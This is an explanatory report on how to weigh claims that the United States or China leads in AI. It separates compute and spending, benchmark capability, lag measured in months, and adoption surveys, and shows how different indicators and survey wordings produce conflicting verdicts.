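# Adoption, capability and effectiveness in claims about which country leads in AI

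## What it means to say that a country leads in AI

In 2026, claims that a country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) nearly always compare the United States with China. People support these claims with figures as different as spending on data centres, chips installed, test scores, and numbers of chatbot users or factory robots. They usually draw broader conclusions about economic strength or military power from just one of these figures. Two people can accept the same figures and still name different leaders because they disagree about which figure matters.

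More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is, but many are unsure. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults that Pew ran from 22 to 28 June. In it, 36% named China as more advanced in developing AI, 12% named the United States, 18% thought the two were about equally advanced, and 33% were not sure. Republicans and Democrats both named China more often than the United States, and so did people who use chatbots.

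President Trump holds the opposite view. "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way," he said on the day Pew published its poll. Seth and Quaggin report his remarks alongside the poll in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. In an earlier clip, which opens Hass's June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Trump said the US was leading by "a lot".

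Pew Research Center did not tell its respondents what "more advanced" meant. The question in its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) refers only to "developing" AI "overall", so respondents could answer sincerely with different things in mind, such as chatbots or robots on an assembly line. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, Alina Polyakova said that who is winning "depends on what you measure". In her view, capability and capital favour the United States, cost and industrial capacity favour China, and battlefield use favours Ukraine.

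### From inputs to advantage

Polyakova's measures are easier to weigh when sorted into six steps, each of which people expect to produce the next: inputs, capability, adoption, depth of use, effectiveness and advantage. A country that is ahead at one step can be behind at the next.

*Inputs* are what a country puts into AI: money, chips, electricity, data and skilled people. The input analysts discuss most is *compute*, the computing power available for training AI models or running them for users. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model is called inference. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. He also says China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generation since 2020, against roughly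 200 in the United States. Anyone who claims that a country leads in inputs therefore needs to specify which input.

*Capability* is what the AI systems available to a country can do when tested, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, so a model can stop being one without changing if others surpass it.

A country can have more or less AI capability than its inputs, such as money and data centres, would suggest. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that China's best models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". That gap is small compared with the difference in spending. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan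 attributes the small gap to efficient model design, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. Inputs can also sit unused. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) repeats an estimate from March 2025 that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. The estimate is old and an upper bound, but a count of data centres would not show whether any were idle.

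*Adoption* is the share or number of people, firms or military units that use AI at all. A strong model can have few users. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its first month, it drew only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese model, had drawn in its first month on the same site, although R1 scored lower on all eight of CAISI's benchmarks. Downloads leave out people who use a model through its maker's website, so the gap in users may be smaller than tenfold.

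*Depth of use* is how often people use AI, for which tasks, and how far they have reorganised work around it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which reports a February survey, found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots but only about a quarter use them daily. Even a count of daily users doesn't distinguish someone who asks for recipes from someone who has handed over a firm's bookkeeping.

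*Effectiveness* is the change that using AI causes in a result that matters, such as output per hour or a mission achieved. It is hard to establish because it requires showing that AI caused the change. An insurer could rebuild its claims department around AI and still settle claims no faster and no more cheaply, because its staff spend the time they saved checking the system's mistakes. It would be using AI extensively, but to no effect. JPMorganChase puts American firms' AI spending at $490 billion in 2025 and finds that the productivity gains meant to justify such investment have not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. Something like the insurer's experience may be happening on a larger scale, or it may be too early for the gains to appear. Gains in particular firms could also be real but too small to move a national statistic.

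*Advantage* is a country's effectiveness relative to a named rival's, for a named purpose and at a named time. If AI makes American and Chinese call centres equally more productive, both countries benefit but neither gains an advantage over the other. A country can also gain from its rival's technology. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, deciding what to do next.) Any money Airbnb saves this way is an American gain that depends on Chinese capability, so it is unclear how a tally of national "wins" should count it.

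The same difference is clearer in war. Polyakova reports that AI guidance has raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes under Russian jamming from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. The advantage this gives Ukraine depends on how much Russia's drones have improved over the same months.

### Indicators and the variables behind them

People cannot observe capability or effectiveness directly, so they rely on *indicators*, numbers that they take to stand for one or the other. An exam mark, for example, is an indicator of what a student knows, and some AI tests are themselves exams.

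When CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it borrowed a method from the design of exams called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student with an unseen ability θ, and each task as a question with an unseen difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time, and its chances rise as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI ran many models through many tasks and looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted the pattern of successes and failures. It then converted θ into points, on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and the American model GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds. Measured by release dates, DeepSeek's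 model was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own report had placed the model roughly level with American models only two months old. The report's numbers seem accurate, since CAISI reran one of the benchmarks, a set of hard science questions, and got the same result. The two accounts differ mainly in their choice of tests. On those science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. A developer can pick the benchmarks on which its model looks best, and the questions in a public benchmark may have been in a model's training data. CAISI's results also call for some care because it belongs to one of the two rival governments, but it settled on its list of tests before it saw any scores.

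The unit of measurement can also mislead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance difference between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A month later, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Both can be true, because a test cannot distinguish well between models that both score near full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on one mathematics contest and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%, but the full set of tests placed the models about eight months apart.

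A claim about which country leads in AI can also rest on a sound number that measures something else. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied largely on the rankings of Arena, a company that asks users which of two models' answers they prefer. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models there in front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. Within a week, the British and American testing institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed about half the steps on average, and the strongest American models completed nearly nine tenths. Arena's ranking is a good indicator of whose web pages users prefer, but a poor indicator of skill in cyber operations and an even poorer one of whether America leads in AI.

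Pew's poll is open to the same misreading. It carefully measured what Americans believed in late June, more than two weeks before Kimi K3 came out, but it gives almost no information about which country's models are better. User counts raise the same problem, since published adoption figures for the two countries contradict one another. Country rankings do too, because they combine many indicators into a single score.

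### Two views of what decides the contest

People also disagree about which variable matters most, so better measurement would not end the argument. JPMorganChase describes the American and Chinese strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won", with the United States betting on frontier capability and China on wide deployment.

The American AI developer Anthropic states the frontier view most plainly in *2028* (2026). The essay divides the competition into four fronts (the intelligence of models, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and holds that "Intelligence is the most important". It argues that better models drive adoption and sales by themselves, speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, and help to build the next models, so a lead in compute and capability tends to grow. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field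 a new military or cyber ability within weeks of a model acquiring it. The company sells frontier models, and its essay asks for tighter controls on the chips that its Chinese competitors can buy. Trump's position is close to Anthropic's. He has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world."

On the deployment view, the leading country is the one that uses AI most widely and effectively. Chan says Chinese policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work) than in technology that improves manufacturing, health care and government services. China's "AI Plus" programme exists to spread AI through these sectors. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, made the business case in *Rethinking AI development* in early 2025, where he described the contest for the smartest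 model as open only to the few companies that can each invest $60–80 billion a year in computing infrastructure. That September, according to Telecom Live's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* (2025), he argued that success should be measured by speed of adoption. Alibaba has an interest in promoting this view, since it gives away open-weight models and has less to spend than its American rivals. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the Chinese emphasis on adoption partly to tighter capital and scarcer high-end compute.

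Some who don't have that stake also hold this view. One answer in an interview from Harvard's Rajawali Institute reads, "Model performance and AGI are not the end game – diffusion is," where diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy and society. An essay in American Affairs, a US policy journal, complains that Americans rarely measure themselves on the things China has chosen to emphasise, and warns against assuming that China is settling for second best. JPMorganChase argues that a model that is 90% as capable and far cheaper will win most everyday work, and that each new user generates data and feedback that improve the next version. It also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on earlier technological revolutions, in which wide adoption could matter at least as much as discovery.

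The two camps partly agree. Anthropic grants that China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence by putting near-frontier systems to work faster and more effectively, and Chan wants the United States to keep its edge in frontier models. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how much a lead of less than a year matters. A few months' head start may grow into a lead that a follower cannot close if AI speeds up its own development. But if the follower has an equivalent model within a year, the lead may be gone before most factories and hospitals have changed how they work.

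Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, if it could solve its shortage of compute, because it had the electricity, more researchers and a more coordinated effort to bring AI into the whole economy. Over the past year he has come to doubt this, because the gap in compute is still widening and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

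## From spending and computing power to what models can do

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year. These can both be true because turning money into a capable model takes several steps. A company announces a plan, spends the money, installs chips, keeps them in use and trains a model, which then passes or fails tests. Some value is lost at each step, and the losses differ between the two countries.

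### From commitments to money spent

The largest spending figures are for future commitments. In late October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in such commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Annual capital spending is much smaller. According to Fortune's October figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, after about $410 billion in 2025.

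Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies plan to spend roughly forty times that in 2026, but this compares four companies with one. Chan also puts Microsoft's AI capital spending for 2025 at about $80 billion, between four and five times Alibaba's yearly figure.

Reports can also count planned data centres as built. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, writes that the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. The note's appendix lists what looks like the same figure, 5,796 megawatts, as planned investment for 2024 to 2026. If the appendix has the right label, some of the capacity counted as added in 2024 may only have been planned.

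Another common figure is private investment in AI. According to *Where has Chinese AI gone* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China for 2025. That is a 23-fold difference, and SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* says China drew nearly level while spending "23 times less money". But these figures leave out Chinese state funding. Haag cites research that traced about $184 billion from local governments' venture funds to nearly 10,000 AI firms.

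The state figure also has problems. *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, draws on the same research and notes that it covers 2000 to 2023 and counts firms in big data and facial recognition as AI firms. ITIF adds that Chinese state funds in general have tended to raise less than planned, and that many have failed to invest what they had. The 20-year, $138 billion fund for AI and quantum technology that China announced in March 2025 is therefore better read as a commitment than as spending.

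Estimates of the American lead in AI venture capital vary widely, even though such investment should be easy to count. ITIF's database shows $605 billion going into American AI companies and $86 billion into Chinese ones from 2014 to 2024, a ratio of seven to one. Haag's note cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of $598 billion and $276 billion for 2012 to 2024, about two to one. The Chinese totals differ threefold while the American totals nearly agree, so most of the uncertainty in these comparisons is about China.

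### From money to chips

What a given sum buys depends on the price per chip and on how good each chip is. Export controls bar Chinese chip factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They make do with older machines that print the finest patterns in several passes. More chips come out faulty that way, Chan explains, and each working chip costs more. Anyone who inferred China's compute from its spending at American prices would get too high a number. (American intelligence analysts met the same problem from the other side in 1976, when they roughly doubled their estimate of Soviet defence spending without finding any more weapons.)

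Comparing chip counts instead of spending can also mislead, because chips differ in speed and memory. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. Chan expects these chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best on both measures. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

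China can supply the electricity more easily. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's figures. About 80% of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which generate power only when there is enough sun or wind, so the capacity figures overstate the extra electricity. The surplus adds to China's computing power only if China has chips to use it.

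Researchers compare different chips by converting them to a common unit of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Other measures of the two countries' computing power give very different ratios.

| Indicator | United States | China | US figure divided by China's | Source |
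|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 | *Where has Chinese AI gone* |
| Data centres, 2024 | 4,049 | 379 | 11 | Haag |
| AI compute by country of arrival, since 2022 | 72% of world | about 10% | 7 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Known AI supercomputers, to July 2025 | 74% of sample | 14% of sample | 5 | Haag |
| Installed servers, 2024 | 33.4 million | 21.2 million | 1.6 | Haag |
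| Electricity generating capacity | 1,293 gigawatts | about 3,200 gigawatts | 0.4 | Haag |

Of these measures, the compute installed in each country is the closest to what an AI developer needs. Most servers do ordinary work such as hosting websites, and a count of data centres gives a small building the same weight as a gigawatt campus. The supercomputer shares come from a sample that covers only 10 to 20% of the world total. Haag also warns against using the Top500, a public list of the fastest supercomputers, because China stopped reporting its machines around 2023. The list has understated China's share since then.

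Old figures are especially weak evidence about computing power. Bogaart and colleagues find that quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly 60% of installed compute is less than a year old, so a share measured in mid-2025 covers a minority of the chips now running.

### Capacity at home and capacity rented abroad

Companies in one country can use chips that are counted in another. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, uses chips that count as Malaysian. Chan lists such overseas compute among the reasons Chinese labs have kept close to American ones.

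Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad could matter a great deal. If 72% of the world's compute went to the United States and 10% to China, the other 18% went elsewhere. If Chinese companies rented a third of that 18%, they would have the use of 16% of the world's compute, and the American lead would fall from about seven to one to four and a half to one. The one-third share is hypothetical, but any claim about "China's compute" needs either an estimate of how much is rented abroad or a statement that it covers only chips inside China.

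Smuggling has a similar effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data that suggest $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is tiny compared with American capital spending, but about a sixth of what Alibaba plans to invest in a year.

### Idle chips

How much computing a country gets from its chips depends partly on utilisation, the share of time they spend doing useful work. A country with 100 chips that are busy 30% of the time gets less computing done than one with 40 equally good chips that are busy 80% of the time.

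In March 2025, according to Haag, Chinese outlets reported that up to 80% of the country's *newly built* computing resources were idle. JPMorganChase repeats the estimate in a broader form, that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. Local officials, and companies looking for somewhere to invest during the property slump, had built data centres that fell short of industry standards. Demand was also shifting from training models to running them for users, and many new centres were in rural areas with cheap land and power, too far from those users to respond quickly. The government began assessing existing centres and moved to sell off unused compute. In October 2025, Haag thought it was still unclear whether China could put them to productive use.

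Chan told Congress in April 2026 that limited access to compute constrains Chinese labs, especially startups, and Wang was still writing about a shortage that November. Neither measured how many of the idle centres had found customers, so the centres' present status is uncertain and the 80% can't be taken as a current rate. A shortage doesn't show that the centres have filled up, because a lab that needs thousands of fast chips in one place cannot train its model on slow ones scattered across several provinces.

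### From chips to a trained model

Chips in use either train models or run them for users. The same amount of training computation can produce much better models in some cases than in others, and China has built better models than we would expect from its spending and computing power.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing used to train individual models, alongside their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It estimates that the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and scored 139. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out nine months later and scored 145, with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eightieth as many. Kimi K2 Thinking had the benefit of nine months of new methods, but the two computing estimates would need a combined error of about a factor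 of 80 before it matched Grok 3's computing.

Some of the saving comes from engineering. Chinese labs rely heavily on a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. They also store the model's parameters with fewer digits, which reduces memory and computing but may reduce accuracy. Some of the saving also comes from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. A lab that does this benefits from the computing another developer used to build the stronger model, but a count of the operations in the lab's own training run leaves that computing out. Chan told Congress that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress, because American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese labs publish.

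The low costs quoted for building Chinese models need the same care. SAN repeats the claim that DeepSeek built R1 in two months for less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1, and covers only the final training run, priced at an assumed rental rate. It leaves out earlier research and experiments.

Greater efficiency may not be a lasting substitute for chips. American labs can read the Chinese papers and apply the same methods with far more compute, and Chan notes that they are already working on some of the same efficiency improvements.

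### Where the "3 percent" comes from

The gap of around 3% that China Daily reported in October comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Its analyst Robert Lea compared the highest Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the American score.

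The gap on this measure shrank from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But comparing only the best model from each country leaves out how other models rank. DeepSeek's model came sixth, behind five models from outside China, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese.

Whether 3% is small depends on the job. On a single question whose answer a person will check, two extra failures in a hundred hardly matter, and a lower price may matter more. Small differences compound over long jobs. If a task has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks (0.99⁵⁰), while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36%.

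Chinese models seem weaker on long jobs. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives more weight to users' experience and actual deployment than to benchmarks. It finds Chinese models close to Western ones on short tasks and on work in Chinese. But in programming jobs that run for hours across many files and tools, the Chinese models lose track of information and make mistakes more often. According to the analysis, that gap will probably take another one to two years to close, much longer than a 3% difference would suggest.

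A large score gap can also be unimportant. If a shop needs a model to sort customer emails and two models do it without trouble, a 40-point difference between them in advanced mathematics doesn't matter to the shop.

### How many months behind

The gap between Chinese and American models is easier to picture in months than in scores. To measure it, an analyst finds the first American model that reached a Chinese model's score and counts the time between the two releases. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testers at CAISI put the lag at about eight months in April 2026.

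The length of the lag depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In December 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 7.4 points below GPT-5.2's 152.0. Epoch AI finds that the leading models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, 7.4 points is about six months. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gap would be 15 months.

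Progress has since sped up. The top score was 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by the following November, a rise of 20 points in a year. When scores rise faster, a lag measured in months can shrink without the models getting any closer in ability. In a related comparison, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* shows that the strongest open-weight models in July were Chinese. The 8-point gap is at least as large as the one between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, even though four months is a much shorter lag than seven.

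People in the industry give a wider range. DeepSeek placed its V4 models three to six months behind the leaders, according to crypto.news' *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily in October that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hamper Chinese labs. SAN quotes Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, as putting the chance of China overtaking the United States within three to five years "below 20 percent". He had no obvious reason to understate his country's chances.

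### One model, several verdicts

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced the model on 16 July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into an index, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world.

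On Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which is based on users' votes, Kimi K3 came first with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. Arena's scale works like the one for chess ratings, so a 48-point lead means that users would prefer Kimi K3's work only about 57 times in 100. Votes show whether people like the result, which fixed tests miss, but voters can't easily see a security hole in the code behind an attractive page.

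By contrast, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the cyber assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Experts disagreed about whether China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had, and that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China). In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model but contrasted Moonshot's claim of near parity with the government assessment.

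The timing of a comparison also matters. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new American models. A comparison made the week after one country's release will make that country look stronger than it is. An average over a year or more, such as Epoch AI's, is a better basis for a claim about who leads.

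### What distorts the tests

Near-perfect scores can hide large differences, even between one company's models. In CAISI's April evaluation, GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored 96% and 93% on one mathematics contest but were more than 500 points apart across the full set of tests. Harder tests take time to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

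Developers can also tune a model to a known test, which raises its score more than it improves the model's real work. Private tests reduce this problem, and CAISI uses two, but evaluators still have to choose what to measure and how to weight it. CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, which suits a security agency better than a school. Its one cyber benchmark counts for as much as three mathematics contests combined. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the cyber benchmark and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, while the two models nearly tied on the mathematics contests.

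CAISI's parent agency, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), describes CAISI as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while independent measurements show it roughly constant. This objection concerns the trend; CAISI's figure for the size of the lag, eight months, is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found with a different set of tests.

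Price comparisons should use models of similar ability. *Where has Chinese AI gone* describes DeepSeek V3.2 as 33 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.7, which is a more capable model. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than that of GPT-5.4 mini.

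### Models that nobody outside can use

Rankings usually cover only publicly available models, and companies finish models well before releasing them. An internet forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By release date, China was less than two months behind. But Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and Moonshot had probably finished Kimi K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Based on when the models existed, the post estimates the gap at about six months.

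The six-month estimate depends on a guess about Moonshot's schedule. Which date to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research and might let its government use it for cyber operations, so unreleased models belong in a comparison of what the two countries could do in those areas. For hospitals and factories that can't get access to unreleased models, the relevant comparison is between released ones, and an American factory can download Kimi K3 as easily as a Chinese factory can.

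### Papers and patents

Before large-scale testing of models against each other was possible, analysts often compared countries by their research papers and patents. ITIF's figures for 2023 show why this is misleading. China had about 12,450 publications on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material) and the United States about 12,030, but American organisations produced 61 notable machine learning models that year and Chinese organisations 15. Citations reflected the gap in models more closely. Five of the ten most cited organisations in generative AI were American and only one was Chinese.

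Patents were an even worse guide to what the models could do. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 38,000 generative AI inventions from China in the decade to 2023 and about 6,300 from the United States. China had six times as many, even though its large models were, by Zhang's account, two to three years behind at the time. A patent application shows that someone wanted legal protection for an idea, but the idea may be minor, and a company may prefer to keep its best methods secret.

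Secrecy also distorts the count of papers. Chan told Congress that American companies now share less of their most advanced research, so a fall in American papers could mean that the work has become more valuable.

Counting papers can still be useful as an early sign of people and ideas. In 2022, when Chinese models were far behind, as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese. Someone who took that seriously would have been less surprised by DeepSeek in 2025 than someone who looked only at the models available in 2022. Papers also let readers trace a method from one lab to another, as when Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's way of handling long texts with less computing power. Patents may reveal work on industrial uses that chatbot benchmarks don't cover, though counting them can't show whether any factory uses the inventions.

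## Counting the people and firms that use AI

Researchers count AI users by surveying people or firms, or by examining the records that software keeps of its use. A survey can cover every AI product at once, but the result depends on how the question is worded, who answers it, and whether managers know what their staff are doing. Usage records don't rely on anyone's memory, but a company has records only for its own products, so it has to estimate the use of other products to produce a national figure.

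Both methods have been used to compare the United States and China, with conflicting results about which country is ahead. Figures for a single country can also differ widely, as they do for the United States.

### One country, many figures

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In November, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Someone could cite any of these three figures as "the American adoption rate".

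Company size explains part of the gap between the share of firms that use AI and the share of employees who do. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026), and each employs many people. In a group of nine companies with 10 workers each and one with 910, if only the large one uses AI, then 10% of the companies use it, but up to 91% of the workers may. Employees also use AI without telling their employers. A receptionist who pastes emails into ChatGPT counts as a user in Gallup's survey, but whoever fills in the firm's Census form may not know about it.

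Results also depend on the period a survey covers. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked about the last two weeks, while Gallup's 53% includes employees who open a chatbot every few months. The answer options can also change the result. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, and surveys with such an option found fewer people with a positive view. A survey of AI use could have the same problem if it offered "rarely" as well as "never".

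Pew's February 2026 survey found that about half of American adults used chatbots. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) used usage records to put the share of working-age Americans who used AI at 31.3% in the first quarter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compiles surveys of firms and individuals from late 2025, whose results differ just as widely.

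| Who is in the count | What counts as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Use by the business | End of 2025 | about 18% | Allen |
| Firms | Use by the business | Reported December 2026 | about 25% | Census Bureau |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Employees | At work, at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
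| Employees | At work, daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Adults | Chatbots, for any purpose | February 2026 | about 50% | Pew |
| People aged 15 to 64 | Generative AI, from usage records | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | Microsoft |

Comparing a Chinese survey of employees with the US Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI could make China look far ahead, even if people in the two countries used AI equally.

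### A new question at the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's figures come from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until late 2025, the survey asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could honestly have answered no. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) quotes this wording and shows the share answering yes rising from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. The Bureau then changed its method to count AI use in any business function, and by the end of 2025 the share was about 18%.

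Most of that sudden rise probably came from the change in method. Allen reports that the rate had grown by 68% in the year to September, before the change. At that pace, 9.7% in early August would have become about 12% by the end of December, so the new method would account for roughly six of the eight extra points. The rate then stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The later rise to a quarter is better evidence that more firms have taken up AI, because all the figures being compared come from after the change.

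People who miss the break can mistake it for growth. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an article by the software vendor Digit Software, treats the Census figures for manufacturers as a single series. They rise from 1.8% in September 2023 to 4.36% in 2025 and 13.9% in February 2026. The Census Bureau introduced its new question between the last two figures, where the rise is steepest.

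*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an older, mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, of which 22.8% reported some use of AI in 2021. This figure is not directly comparable with the two later ones for manufacturing. If all three measured the same thing, American manufacturers would have abandoned more than nine tenths of their AI between 2021 and 2023 and then increased its use nearly eightfold. The surveys count different units, since a company with 30 plants can appear 30 times in a count of plants but only once in a count of firms. The 2021 survey was also designed specifically to find industrial AI, and it counted even slight use. The rate is far lower when McElheran and colleagues weight the plants by how intensively they use AI.

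### How Microsoft estimates a country's AI users

Microsoft uses the same method for the United States and China in its *AI User Share*, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it is calculated.

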